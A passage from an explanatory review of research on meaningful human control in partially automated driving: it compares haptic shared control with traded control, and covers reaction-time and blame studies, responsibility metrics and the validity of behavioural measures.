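Drivers rated haptic shared control higher than traded control on having sufficient control, understanding the car, working together with it, safety and trust. Their ratings of feeling understood and feeling responsible did not differ significantly between the modes. All these comparisons were exploratory, because the researchers had made no predictions about them.

The comparisons come from the same models as the slopes, so they also hold behaviour constant. They estimate how differently drivers would rate the two modes if reaction times, takeovers and the other measures were equal. But drivers reacted faster and had more takeovers in haptic shared control. If shared control causes the faster reactions, the adjustment removes some of its effect on the ratings. Comparing the ratings without the behavioural measures would show the total difference between the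 modes.

Drivers rated their responsibility as high in both modes. George and colleagues had told them that they remained fully responsible and had to intervene when the car behaved unsafely, so the ratings may largely reflect the instructions. The researchers find this troubling in itself, because telling drivers they were responsible seems to have been enough to make them feel responsible, even though the system's faults could have made it hard for them to do what was expected.

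### What drivers wrote after the experiment

At the end of the experiment, drivers described situations in which they had felt in control or not, understood or not, and so on for each of the seven ratings. George and colleagues sorted the answers into 47 factors concerning drivers' attitudes, the interaction through the steering wheel or the car's motion.

Some comments help explain the ratings. Drivers felt more in control when they could override the car easily and always had access to the steering. Four mentioned the effort of readjusting after an abrupt takeover. Gentle torque helped drivers understand what the car was about to do, but strong torque felt intrusive. One driver felt misunderstood when the car returned to its lane too early and nearly caused a crash.

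Drivers' comments on responsibility were more divided. One driver saw their role as supervising in traded control and driving in haptic shared control, and took both seriously. Another felt less responsible in traded control because they were physically disengaged from the wheel, and a third felt less responsible in haptic shared control when the car forced them into certain moves. The average ratings for the two modes may be similar partly because drivers felt less responsible in each mode for different reasons. Distrust also made drivers feel more responsible, so a high responsibility rating does not always indicate a good design.

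Two coders analysed the answers and initially agreed on only 67% of the factors. Of 57 possible factors, both coders found 38, and each of the other 19 was found by only one. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was −0.20, meaning that they agreed less often than chance would predict. Because each coder had marked more than 80% of the factors as present, the agreement expected by chance was 72%. Neither coder's absences overlapped with the other's, which is unsurprising if a factor was listed only because a coder had noticed it. George and colleagues preferred Gwet's AC1, which is less affected when most factors are marked as present, and which came to 0.54. The coders then settled their disagreements by discussion.

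Many of the factors are based on comments from one or two people. These comments show what can affect a driver's experience, but not how common each effect is.

### Tesla drivers on their own readiness

In *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems*, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025) examined what people said about using automation in their own cars, rather than in a simulator, where drivers know that the experiment will soon be over. They reanalysed 99 interviews, averaging 78 minutes, with users of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta. The interviewers had not asked about meaningful human control, so the researchers looked for statements related to tracking and tracing.

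To assess tracking, the researchers checked whether four safety features had worked as Tesla describes them and whether drivers had felt safe and trusted them. More than 80% of the relevant passages about lane keeping and blind-spot monitoring were positive on both counts. Accounts of emergency braking and collision warnings were more mixed, with complaints that the car braked for no reason or missed debris on the road. Sometimes a feature worked as specified but the driver still felt unsafe, for example when the car stayed in its lane but passed too close to parked vehicles.

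No interview passage described a feature malfunctioning while the driver felt positive about it. The evidence for both the malfunction and the feeling came from the driver's own account, which could not include malfunctions the driver did not notice. The interviews therefore cannot show whether drivers notice when automation fails, and they could not reveal the most worrying case, in which a driver trusts a feature without noticing that it is failing.

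For tracing, Suryana and colleagues compared drivers' accounts with Tesla's instructions.

| Instruction | What drivers mentioned | Number of drivers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep both hands on the wheel | using both hands | 39 |
| | using one hand | 13 |
| | that it depends on the system | 16 |
| Stay alert | watching their surroundings | 17 |
| | motorway driving, where some paid less attention | 7 |
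| | that it depends on the system | 26 |
| Be ready to correct the car | being ready to steer | 19 |
| | being ready to use the pedals | 10 |
| | that it depends on the system | 28 |
| Keep control and responsibility | accepting this | 19 |

Drivers who said their readiness to intervene depended on the system were generally more alert and more ready to intervene with Full Self-Driving Beta, which they trusted less, than with Autopilot. One driver felt less prepared with Autopilot because it had made fewer mistakes. Drivers accepted responsibility for the car, but some admitted putting a weight on the wheel to imitate a hand. Suryana and colleagues conclude that the two systems do not fully satisfy the conditions of meaningful human control, and that drivers who accept responsibility do not necessarily stay ready to act.

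This is much better evidence of complacency than the reaction times from Delft, because these drivers had used the systems long enough to get comfortable. It also shows why the Delft result for haptic shared control may not apply to everyday use. Drivers in the simulator trusted shared control more and still reacted faster, but they never had weeks of trouble-free driving that could have made them less attentive.

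The interview figures show how many drivers mentioned a point, so 19 people accepting responsibility does not mean that the other 80 rejected it. Suryana and colleagues recruited drivers through online Tesla groups, had no driving data to compare with the accounts, and did not have a second coder check their classification.

### Feeling in control while a machine helps

Psychologists call the feeling of controlling events through one's own actions the sense of agency. Experiments can vary how much control a person has and test whether this feeling changes with it. In *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* (Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada, 2021), participants used a joystick to try to keep a cursor on the centre of a moving target while a computer secretly reduced their error by a set percentage or, in some trials, increased it. After each trial they rated their control and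 their performance from 1 to 7.

With 33% assistance, participants felt more in control than when they steered the cursor without assistance. With 80, 85 or 90%, their ratings did not differ significantly from those for unassisted control, although the computer was removing most of their errors. They felt less in control only at 95% and above. This is probably because the cursor went where they wanted, and they attributed that to themselves.

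Wen, Yun and colleagues (2021), in *Deceleration Assistance Mitigated the Trade-off Between Sense of Agency and Driving Performance*, found something similar in a driving simulator. A car cut in ahead of the driver and slowed abruptly. In half of the trials, the driver's car braked automatically after 0.1 seconds, whereas people needed about 0.7 seconds to reach the pedal. The 19 drivers, all young men, did not know about this system. With the automatic braking, they rated their own performance higher and kept a steadier speed afterwards, but their ratings of control were almost the same with and without it (p = 0.888).

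Help that people notice, however, often lowers their sense of agency. In the simulator experiment described in *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, the automation steered only when the car was leaving the road, but drivers still felt less in control than in manual driving, probably because the intervention was obvious. *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025) reports that more robot autonomy improved people's performance but lowered their sense of agency. In *Agency-preserving robotic assistance for grasp slip recovery in body-powered prostheses*, help with a slipping object reduced users' sense of agency less when it came 0.4 to 0.5 seconds after the slip, about when they would have reacted themselves.

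Felt control sometimes follows actual control closely. In *The effects of prediction errors and movement speed on pseudo-haptic sensations*, participants' ratings rose with every increase in their share of control over a cursor. In Ueda and colleagues' assisted trials, felt control stayed high, possibly because the computer moved the cursor closer to the participants' goal.

These experiments suggest that drivers judge their control partly by whether the car does what they intended. That fits the Delft finding on torque conflict, since a driver feels conflict when the car does something else. A driver's rating of control may therefore be least informative when the automation is working well, because the driver can easily mistake the car's steering for their own.

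### What a single rating can establish

Even a long questionnaire may predict driving behaviour only weakly. In *Self-Perception Versus Objective Driving Behavior*, Haselberger, Schick and Müller (2024) had 62 people in Germany describe their driving style in a 57-item questionnaire and then drive an instrumented car on real roads. The questionnaire scores correlated modestly but significantly with measured behaviour, mainly with acceleration and jerk. Drivers varied widely in how they took curves. The study concerned general habits in manual driving, so it does not show how well drivers can rate their control in a particular run, but it gives little reason to expect answers to a single question to correlate strongly with behaviour.

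Random error weakens any link between a rating and a measure. If reliability is the share of the variation in a score that is not random error, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the rating × reliability of the measure)

As a hypothetical example, if felt control and a steering measure had a true correlation of 0.5 and reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.7, the expected correlation in the data would be 0.32. Asking several questions about the same concept lets researchers average out some of the measurement error and check whether the answers agree. George and colleagues used only one question for each rating, but repeated it after every run.

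Repeating a question does not help if the question is ambiguous. A driver who always takes "responsible" to mean "legally liable" will answer consistently, but not about the feeling the researchers had in mind. A driver's general impression of the run may also influence all seven answers. Drivers gave haptic shared control higher ratings on five of the seven questions, which could mean that it improved five different things or just that they liked it better.

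A single question is more useful for comparing two modes than for judging either one. Each driver at Delft answered the same questions about both modes and presumably understood them the same way both times. The difference between the ratings is therefore reasonable but preliminary evidence that drivers experienced this version of shared control more favourably. But no score on the scale marks the point where control becomes sufficient, and an average of 8 out of 10 would not show that drivers could have avoided the motorcyclist.

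Ratings can still supply information that sensors cannot. Suryana (2026), in *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, concludes that driving data can capture aspects of tracking in individual events, but that tracing cannot be inferred from behaviour alone. Drivers can at least say whether they knew they were responsible, but researchers would have to ask the engineers who approved the motorcycle detector whether they knew its limits.

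## Tests of whether the driver could have prevented the outcome

Neither a steering record nor a driver's rating of control shows whether the driver could have avoided a crash. Suppose the automation turns towards a motorcyclist, the car hits the motorcyclist 1.3 seconds later, and the driver starts to steer after 1.5 seconds. The record shows the driver steered too late. To find out whether the driver could have steered in time, an analyst has to know what an attentive person can do in that situation, or which manoeuvres would still have avoided the crash.

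Courts ask the same question after real crashes. Accident reconstruction experts calculate whether a driver with a normal reaction time could have avoided the collision. A revised UN rule requires newly built cars to record what their assistance systems did in the five seconds before a crash, so experts will increasingly have to answer this question for drivers who were supervising automation.

### Reaction times when the automation goes wrong

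The standard reaction times that experts use come from manual driving and allow 0.6 to 1.2 seconds for steering in a sudden emergency. In *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, Paula, Bauder and colleagues (2023) sought reaction times for drivers whose automation makes a mistake. They had 32 people aged 24 to 46 drive a moving-base simulator in Ingolstadt, with no distractions and the danger clearly visible.

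One mistake happened in a bend, after almost 9 km without an error. The car drifted over the centre line towards an oncoming vehicle, and a warning appeared 0.35 seconds later. The steering assistance could not exceed a sideways acceleration of 3 m/s², the limit in UN rules, so it could follow a bend with a radius of 190 m only up to about 86 km/h. The researchers had seen a Volkswagen and a Tesla leave their lanes in the same way on a real road.

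One driver, who had little confidence in such systems, was already steering manually. The other 31 left their lane. Of these, 29 had their hands on or between their knees, because the system let them take their hands off the wheel for 15 seconds at a time.

| Part of the steering reaction | Average | 90% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Processing the situation, until the hands move | 0.37 s | 0.25–0.49 s |
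| Moving the hands to the wheel and starting to steer | 0.44 s | 0.34–0.54 s |
| Turning the wheel to its largest angle | 0.65 s | 0.59–0.71 s |
| Total | 1.46 s | 1.18–1.74 s |

The range of 1.18 to 1.74 seconds covers the driver's whole reaction. Automation adds one part of it, the time drivers need to get their hands to the wheel, which is about 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. Paula and colleagues obtained the range by adding up the limits for the three parts of the reaction. Those limits describe averages, so many drivers would fall outside the range, and an expert who treated 1.74 seconds as the slowest normal reaction would be too strict.

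Nobody drove the same bend manually for comparison, but Paula and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Shen and Neyens that included manual drivers. When a crosswind pushed the car towards the oncoming lane, drivers took 1.27 seconds to steer with partial automation and 0.69 seconds without it.

Paula and colleagues conclude that drivers cannot avoid leaving their lane in such a bend unless the system warns them beforehand. This conclusion depends partly on their decision to measure reactions from the moment the front wheel crossed the centre line, which they chose because drivers reported recognising the need to act at about that point. Anyone who waits that long has already left the lane, but this does not prove that nobody could have acted sooner. Whether drivers could have prevented the outcome also depends on which outcome is meant. The oncoming vehicle was 2.75 seconds away when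 drivers crossed the line, and they were back in their lane after 1.91 seconds on average, so the average driver failed to prevent the lane departure but had time to prevent the collision.

### Phantom braking

The same 32 people experienced phantom braking, in which the car brakes hard for an obstacle that is not in its way. A truck was following, and they could override the braking only by pressing the accelerator.

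| What the driver did before the car stopped | Drivers |
| --- | --- |
| Pressed the accelerator | 7 |
| Put a foot on the accelerator but did not press it | 9 |
| Pressed the brake | 7 |
| Did not move the foot | 9 |

Half of the drivers had read an information sheet, based on the manufacturers' manuals, that explained how to override the system. Two of these 16 drivers overrode the system, compared with five of the 16 who had not read the sheet, but the difference was not significant. The drivers who had read the sheet were also the ones with experience of assistance systems, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of reading and experience. The seven who succeeded took 1.9 seconds on average to press the pedal, and a car braking at 5 m/s² loses 34 km/h in that time.

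Paula and colleagues describe the other 25 as unable to override the braking, but the data show only that they did not override it. The car displayed a collision warning as it braked, so some may have thought the braking was justified and seen no sense in accelerating towards a possible obstacle. These drivers had the authority to override the car and a working pedal, but the false warning made it hard to recognise that they should. A physical test of whether drivers can operate the controls would miss this difficulty.

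### Seeing a hazard and acting on it

Drivers might respond late to a hazard because they see it late. Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues tested this in *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (2026). They gave 48 drivers eye-tracking glasses and had them travel through a simulated town at 30 mph. Each person drove manually and with hands-off Level 2 automation, by day and after dark. Pedestrians walked towards the road, and oncoming cars signalled to turn across the driver's path. In half of the events, the pedestrian or car stopped in time. The researchers told the drivers that the automation could not detect hazards.

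In five of the six types of event, how soon drivers looked at the hazard did not differ significantly between manual and automated driving. In the sixth, they looked sooner with automation, which Lee and colleagues suspect was a chance result. But drivers braked or steered later with automation in all three events that required action. The table shows when they braked or steered, measured from the moment the hazard became real. A negative value means they acted before that moment.

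| Hazard | Manual | Hands-off Level 2 | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pedestrian from the left | −0.58 s | 0.39 s | 0.97 s |
| Pedestrian from the right | 0.02 s | 0.66 s | 0.64 s |
| Oncoming car | −1.64 s | −0.59 s | 1.05 s |

Drivers using automation therefore seem to have seen the hazard in time and waited. Lee and colleagues suggest that some expected the car to respond, despite the instructions, and that others needed time to get their hands to the wheel. Hand movement probably doesn't explain the whole delay, because the Ingolstadt drivers needed only 0.44 seconds for it. Manual drivers were also more likely to react to pedestrians who then stopped, so their earlier reactions were partly ordinary caution.

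A court might consider such a delay a missed opportunity to brake, since the driver had seen the pedestrian. However, these drivers waited longer when they were supervising, even though they knew they had to intervene and met a potential hazard about once a minute. Some of the delay must come from the supervising role itself, which the driver did not design.

In both simulators, the driver's input switched the automation off, as in traded control. Neither experiment included haptic shared control, in which drivers who already have their hands on the wheel would not need time to reach it. George and colleagues found that drivers at Delft reacted faster in haptic shared control, and hand position might be one reason. Lee and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment by Hussain, Large and Harvey, in which drivers responded faster to silent failures with hands-on than with hands-off Level 2 automation.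 To find out how much of the advantage comes from hand position, researchers would have to compare haptic shared control with traded control while drivers keep their hands on the wheel in both.

### Blaming drivers who had little chance

If people blamed drivers only for what they could have prevented, evidence about a driver's ability to prevent a crash would affect who gets the blame. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*. They recruited 250 licensed drivers online and excluded 12 for failing attention checks. Each participant read one of five stories in which a partly automated car drives well for a long time, then encounters an unfamiliar situation and prompts the driver to take over immediately. The driver fails to do so, and the car crashes.

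The driver in the story was attentive, briefly distracted or distracted for longer. The distraction was either deliberate (looking for a podcast or reading the news) or unintentional (thinking about dinner or holiday plans). Participants rated the driver's awareness and ability to take control from 0 to 100, and then rated the responsibility of the driver, the car and the manufacturer.

Participants understood that distraction makes it harder to take over. The published coefficients imply average ability ratings of about 75 for the attentive driver and 41 for the distracted ones. Participants still held the driver mainly responsible, rating the car's responsibility an estimated 65 points lower than the driver's (99% confidence interval 51 to 80) and the manufacturer's 56 points lower (36 to 70).

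Perceived ability had no significant effect on the driver's share. For each extra point of ability, the driver's responsibility rose by 0.07 points (interval −0.07 to 0.23). Even at the top of that interval, the 34-point gap in ability would change responsibility by only about 8 points. This suggests that any effect is small, although random error in the ability ratings may have weakened the measured link. Participants actually blamed distracted drivers more than attentive ones.

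Blaming distracted drivers who could not respond may be less unreasonable than Beckers and colleagues suggest. A driver who chooses to read the news is responsible for being unable to respond, much as a drunk driver is. This argument works less well for mind-wandering, which people can hardly prevent during long periods of supervision. Yet participants blamed drivers about as much for unintentional distraction as for deliberate distraction. Many argued that drivers had agreed to supervise the car and should have expected it to fail. The few who mentioned human limitations, such as slow reactions, assigned the driver less responsibility.

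The claim that drivers could not reasonably avoid these crashes comes from earlier research on supervision, not from the survey. The survey's stories left out how many seconds the driver had to react, and most participants had rarely or never driven a partly automated car. The survey did not vary the control mode, so it cannot show whether people would blame a driver less for a failure in traded control than for the same failure in haptic shared control.

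### Counting the safe options that remain

Another approach is to calculate which manoeuvres would have been safe, whatever a typical driver would have done. George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2023), in *Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility*, start from the idea that a road user who takes away someone else's safe options is partly responsible for what happens to them. For road users A and B, they compare what A did with a default move that the situation calls for:

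A's responsibility for B = (B's safe options after A's default move − B's safe options after A's actual move) / B's safe options after A's default move

A safe option is a move that does not cause a collision, given what everyone else does. The result is limited to between −1 and 1. It is positive if A leaves B fewer safe options than the default would, and negative if A leaves more.

In one of their examples, two cars stand on a narrow lane made up of squares. Each can stay where it is or move up to four squares forwards or backwards, and the default is to stay. If A stays, B has six safe moves. A moves one square towards B, which leaves B five, so A's responsibility is (6 − 5) / 6 = 0.17. At the same time, B moves one square towards A and cuts A's safe moves from four to three, so B's responsibility is 0.25. The cars collide. Both moved equally far, but B's responsibility is higher because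 A had fewer safe moves to begin with.

A related score comes closer to measuring whether B could have prevented the crash. It divides the safe options B has left by those B would have had if everyone else had made their default moves. In the example it is 5/6, or 0.83, so B still had plenty of ways to avoid the collision. If B would normally have had safe options, a score of zero means the others removed all of them.

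The choice of default can reverse the result. If cars in this lane are supposed to keep moving two squares forwards, B has only four safe moves after A's default. A's move of one square then leaves B with more safe moves than the default would, and A's score changes from 0.17 to −0.25. Someone has to decide what a road user ought to do before calculating the score, and that decision is partly moral.

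*Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2025) replaces the squares with a continuous range of accelerations. When a robot cuts across a pedestrian's path, for example, the pedestrian's range of safe accelerations shrinks by 30%, so the robot scores 0.3. A road user who could not have saved the other person whatever they did scores zero, in line with the principle that nobody is responsible for what they could not avoid. However, the calculation covers a short period and leaves out how the situation arose. A driver who sped into a position with no way out could also score zero, whereas tracing would lead back to the decision to speed.

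The original measure also fails when several road users block the same options. If two of them close in on a third from opposite sides, each may score zero, because the other would have caused a collision anyway. George, Guenov and colleagues (2026) solve this by replacing the whole group's moves with default moves and comparing the options again (*Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps*).

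All three papers rely on computer simulations without human drivers, and none of them compares control modes. The continuous version treats road users as points that can accelerate equally in any direction, which is more realistic for pedestrians than for cars. The measure also leaves out what people knew and intended. By this measure, a driver whose hands are on their knees has as many safe options as one already holding the wheel.

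To apply the measure to control modes, researchers would have to count only the manoeuvres that the driver could start in time and carry out against any torque from the automation. George and colleagues do recommend considering people's abilities when setting the parameters. Another obstacle is that the measure treats a car as a single road user. At Delft, it could show how far the car had reduced the motorcyclist's options, but the result would be the same whether the driver or the automation had turned the wheel.

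### The human share of an outcome

In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) propose a measure that divides responsibility between the human and the machine. According to George and colleagues (2025), it uses information theory to estimate how much of the outcome depends on variation that the human introduces. The human's share is zero if the automation's behaviour already determines the outcome, and it grows as the outcome depends more on what the human does.

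This is closer to what a comparison of control modes needs, because it separates the driver's influence from the automation's. But it assumes that researchers can specify how the outcome varies across many cases, so it describes a typical division of influence better than it describes a single crash. It would also have to handle continuous steering, but George and colleagues note that existing models of this kind work with discrete actions.

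The share measures how much the driver influenced the outcome, which can be very different from how much they could have influenced it in an emergency. A low share therefore does not necessarily mean that the driver lacked ability. An attentive person supervising automation that makes no mistakes contributes almost no variation, even though they could have prevented a crash, while a driver who keeps overriding correct steering contributes a lot.

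*Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) describes its demonstration of the model as an initial step and a proof of concept, and leaves more complex automation and other types of interaction to future work. The model would be hard to apply to haptic shared control, because the driver and the automation respond to each other's torque many times a second, which makes it difficult to separate the variation each introduces.

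## What differences and null results can show about meaningful human control

George and colleagues predicted that eight measures would differ between haptic shared control and traded control, and four did. A positive slope in the table means that the measure was higher in traded control than in haptic shared control.

| Measure | Predicted to be higher in | Standardised slope (β) | p | Confirmed |
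| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reaction time | traded control | 1.33 | < 0.001 | yes |
| Takeover count | haptic shared control | −1.37 | < 0.001 | yes |
| Maximum steering torque | traded control | 0.57 | < 0.001 | yes |
| Minimum time to collision | haptic shared control | −0.35 | 0.03 | yes |
| Torque conflict | traded control | −0.10 | 0.42 | no |
| Jerk | traded control | −0.10 | 0.36 | no |
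| Trajectory deviation | haptic shared control | −0.10 | 0.48 | no |
| Steering reversal rate | traded control | 0.00 | 0.99 | no |

The confirmed predictions could suggest that haptic shared control gives drivers more meaningful human control. The other four results could suggest that the modes are about equal. Both conclusions depend on assumptions that the experiment did not test.

### What a null result counts against

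Anyone who uses a measure to compare human control in two modes relies on an argument like this:

1. The modes give drivers different degrees of meaningful human control.
2. The measure changes when the degree of meaningful human control changes.
3. The experiment can detect a change of that size.
4. Therefore, the measure should differ between the modes.

If the measure doesn't differ, at least one of the first three statements is false, but the result does not show which. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes the same problem. When a test does not behave as a theory predicts, the test may not measure the concept, the theory may be wrong, or the experiment may have been a poor way to check the prediction.

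A null result is stronger evidence against a difference between the modes when the other assumptions are better established. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher is 80% sure that the modes differ in human control, 40% sure that the measure reflects human control, and 50% sure that the experiment is sensitive enough. Suppose also that the three assumptions are independent and that the experiment finds a difference exactly when all three are true. After a null result, the researcher should still be 76% sure that the modes differ, while confidence in the measure should fall further, from 40% to 29%. If the researcher had started out 95% sure of the measure and 95% sure of the experiment's sensitivity, the same null result would reduce confidence that the modes differ from 80% to 28%.

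### Possible reasons for the null results at Delft

A measure can miss a real difference. Trajectory deviation did not differ significantly between the modes, but in an exploratory analysis, drivers spent longer in the opposite lane in traded control (β = 0.46, p < 0.001). The cars' paths probably differed, then, but in a way that the average distance from the reference trajectory did not capture.

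Opposite effects can also cancel out, as they did when Bhardwaj and colleagues pooled different kinds of obstacles. This might explain why average torque conflict was almost the same in traded control and haptic shared control. In traded control the automation gives way when the driver pushes, so a conflict should be short. In haptic shared control a conflict can last as long as the driver holds the car off the reference trajectory. This suggests that traded control should produce less conflict, the opposite of the prediction. But one driver described the forces in traded control as more invasive, so short, strong conflicts in that mode may have balanced longer, weaker ones in haptic shared control. Plotting the torques over time would show whether this happened.

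Drivers may also compensate for a worse mode by working harder. *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming* (Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues, 2025) describes control as a process of achieving goals despite disturbances. On this view, good control makes outcomes more alike, so similar outcomes can conceal differences in effort, just as a steady room temperature does not show how hard the heating is working. Drivers at Delft stayed about equally close to the reference trajectory in both modes, but their peak torque was higher in traded control. This is consistent with compensation, although there are other possible explanations.

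With 24 drivers, the experiment may have been too small to detect differences between the modes. The published slopes and p-values imply 90% confidence intervals of roughly −0.30 to 0.10 standard deviations for torque conflict, −0.28 to 0.08 for jerk and −0.33 to 0.13 for trajectory deviation. An equivalence test with a bound of 0.5 standard deviations would find the modes equivalent on all three measures, but a bound of 0.2 would not establish equivalence on any of them. Choosing the bound requires knowing how much extra torque conflict or jerk affects human control, and nobody has established that. The intervals may also be too narrow, because the statistical model allowed for differences between drivers' averages but assumed that the control mode affected every driver equally.

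Finally, the two modes may not differ much in meaningful human control. They shared the same moral operational design domain, driver instructions and designers. Of the four properties that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues derived, the modes were most likely to differ in two: compatible representations, and the ability and authority to control the car.

### Differences that come from the controller

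A significant difference is not sufficient evidence either, because a measure can reflect how the controller works rather than how much control the driver has. The two largest differences at Delft were in reaction time and takeover count, which George and colleagues scored by different rules in the two modes.

In haptic shared control, the researchers counted a reaction as soon as the driver's torque opposed the automation's. A driver who simply holds the wheel still while the automation starts to turn it produces an opposing torque immediately, perhaps before noticing the motorcyclist. In traded control, they counted a reaction when the driver gained authority over the steering. A driver holding the wheel loosely, or not at all, would not have had a reaction recorded that early.

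The rules also made it easier to accumulate takeovers in haptic shared control, where a single push that wavered could count several times.

Maximum steering torque was defined the same way in both modes, but drivers did not have to supply the same share of it. After taking over in traded control, the driver had to supply all the torque for the swerve. In haptic shared control, the automation could supply part of it whenever it was steering in the same direction. The lower peak in haptic shared control might mean that drivers were in better control, or only that the automation supplied some of the torque.

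The remaining difference, in minimum time to collision, is harder to explain by the scoring rules, but it is also the least certain of the four. Its p-value of 0.03 would not pass a strict correction for eight tests, which lowers the threshold to 0.006. If the difference is real, drivers kept a larger safety margin in haptic shared control. This is valuable in itself, but a driverless car that detected the motorcyclist might keep an even larger margin without any driver in control.

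Researchers could separate some of these effects by scoring both modes with the same rule. George and colleagues have published their data and analysis scripts, so others could try this. Researchers could also simulate a passive driver whose arms resist the wheel with a fixed stiffness but who never sees the road. If a measure differs between the modes even for this simulated driver, at least part of the difference comes from the controller.

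### Testing a measure on groups known to differ

A measure of human control should give different results for groups already known to differ in human control, just as a thermometer should give different readings in ice water and boiling water. Cronbach and Meehl counted such comparisons as one kind of evidence for construct validity, along with how well a test's results fit a wider network of predictions. George and colleagues predicted links between behaviour and ratings, which are the beginning of such a network, but the data confirmed only one of them.

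Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden set a more demanding standard in *The Concept of Validity* (2004), under which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. Steering measures cannot meet this standard for meaningful human control as a whole. Suppose two identical cars follow identical paths. One car's engineers know that its detector misses motorcycles and accept responsibility for this, while the other car's engineers do not know about the flaw. The cars may differ in whether responsibility can be traced to someone, but this does not affect the steering data. A steering measure might still be valid for a narrower attribute, such as the driver's ability to correct the car in time.

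Van den Bosch and colleagues came closest to a comparison of known groups, though not with cars. In their simulation, 21 people without medical training played a doctor during a pandemic. They had to assign 16 patients per round to three intensive-care beds, six ward beds or treatment at home. They first worked alone and then tried three ways of working with an AI agent:

- The agent gave information and advice, and the participant decided.
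- The participant assigned some of the patients to the agent.
- The agent triaged all the patients, following instructions that the participant had given in advance.

Van den Bosch and colleagues measured how much control participants felt they had, how well the decisions followed ethical guidelines, and how well they matched values the participants had stated beforehand. In the first two arrangements, participants felt more engaged, could exercise more control and complied better with the guidelines than when the agent triaged everyone.

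The measures can detect differences between team designs, but this does not show that they measure meaningful human control, because nobody had independently established which design provided the most. Van den Bosch and colleagues argue that the best design depends on the task, since a person who has to approve every decision may become overloaded and lose control, while good instructions given in advance can preserve it. They also call compliance with guidelines a weak measure, because a team can comply by coincidence.

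Researchers who compare driving modes have the same problem. Specialists disagree on the direction of the difference, since Abbink expects shared control to keep drivers engaged, whereas De Winter thinks traded control is often better. Manual driving is not a clear benchmark, because a driver who steers manually has more direct influence over the car, but automation that resists a dangerous manoeuvre may respond better to the relevant moral reasons. Each driver at Delft also did one run with manual steering, but it could not settle this, because it always came before the automated runs and included no automation failure.

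It would be more practical to change one component of control at a time. Researchers could give some drivers two seconds to correct an error and others half a second, or limit the automation's torque so that some drivers can overpower it and others can't. These groups would differ in their ability to prevent a collision, and researchers could check this by calculating which manoeuvres remained possible. A valid measure of ability should change with these conditions, but not much when the wheel becomes slightly heavier and is still easy to turn. Passing these tests would validate the measure for ability, but not for the other components of meaningful human control.

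### What behaviour can show about each property

The table applies this approach to the four properties. Behavioural evidence is most useful for the two that concern how the driver and car interact, and least useful for the link to a responsible human.

| Property | Behaviour that would support it | Behaviour that would count against it | Other evidence needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moral operational design domain | The automation stays off wherever its makers have ruled it out | The automation steers on a road its makers have ruled out | Design documents stating where the car ought to operate, and why |
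| Compatible representations | Drivers start steering whenever the car hands over, and rarely have to fight the automation | Drivers let go of the wheel when the car is not steering | Questions about what the car is doing and will do next; the software's record of who has control |
| Ability and authority to control | Drivers correct many different failures in time | Attentive drivers crash even when they respond as fast as people can | Tests of expertise and awareness; the legal division of responsibility |
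| Link to a responsible human | Very little, although a log may show who was steering | The log cannot show whether the driver or the car was steering | Knowledge tests for drivers and engineers; approval records; the law |

Behaviour can more easily show that a property is absent than that it is present. If attentive drivers repeatedly fail to correct a certain error in time, they lack the ability to handle that error, however well they handle others. A single crash is much weaker evidence that they lack it. In *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024) asked five experts how to measure meaningful human control over firefighting robots. The experts pointed out that a person in control can still make a mistake, and that a good outcome does not prove that anyone was in control.

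The experts considered it more informative to observe many situations and calculate how often a person intervenes when the robot is wrong. This is the hit rate:

hit rate = necessary interventions made / situations that required one

A related figure, the true discovery rate, is the share of interventions that were necessary. Suppose a driver corrects seven of eight automation failures but also overrides the car 14 times when it was right. The hit rate is 88%, but the true discovery rate is only 33%. Two of the experts thought unnecessary interventions hardly matter for human control, since the person at least stays involved. That makes sense for a firefighter who takes a decision back from a robot, but an unnecessary swerve into oncoming traffic is more serious, so a study of driving should report both figures.

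When an operator fails to intervene, researchers also need to know why. The experts agreed that a failure caused by overload indicates a lack of meaningful human control, because the system demands more than the operator can do. If the operator missed the problem because of inexperience, training may help. Steering data would look the same in both cases, so Verhagen and colleagues recommend interviewing operators afterwards.

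They also recommend pausing a simulation at random moments to ask questions about the situation. In a driving simulator, the screen could go blank just before the automation fails, and the driver would say where the motorcyclist is and who is steering. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023) similarly distinguishes the experience of control from moral ability, which means having enough expertise, time and awareness of the situation to make the right decision and understand its moral implications.

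### Counting what drivers need to know

Heikoop, Hagenzieker and colleagues (2019) argue in *Human behaviour with automated driving systems* that studying human behaviour is central to both tracking and tracing. A car can respond to a driver's reasons only if the driver can express them through behaviour. Nobody can judge whether drivers understand a car well enough without first working out what they need to understand.

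They call their framework quantitative because it counts the behaviours that each level of automation requires of a newly licensed driver. They took the skills from European driving-test standards, the rules from the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, and the knowledge for handling unfamiliar situations mainly from advanced driving courses.

| Required of the driver | Manual driving | Level 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
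| Skills | 128 | 114 |
| Rules | 254 | 250 |
| Behaviours for unfamiliar situations | 65 | 81 |

By this count, a Level 2 system relieves drivers of only 14 skills and four rules, but adds 16 behaviours for unfamiliar situations. These include working with the automation and understanding which tasks remain with the driver. The framework is good reason to doubt that supervising a car is simply an easier version of driving.

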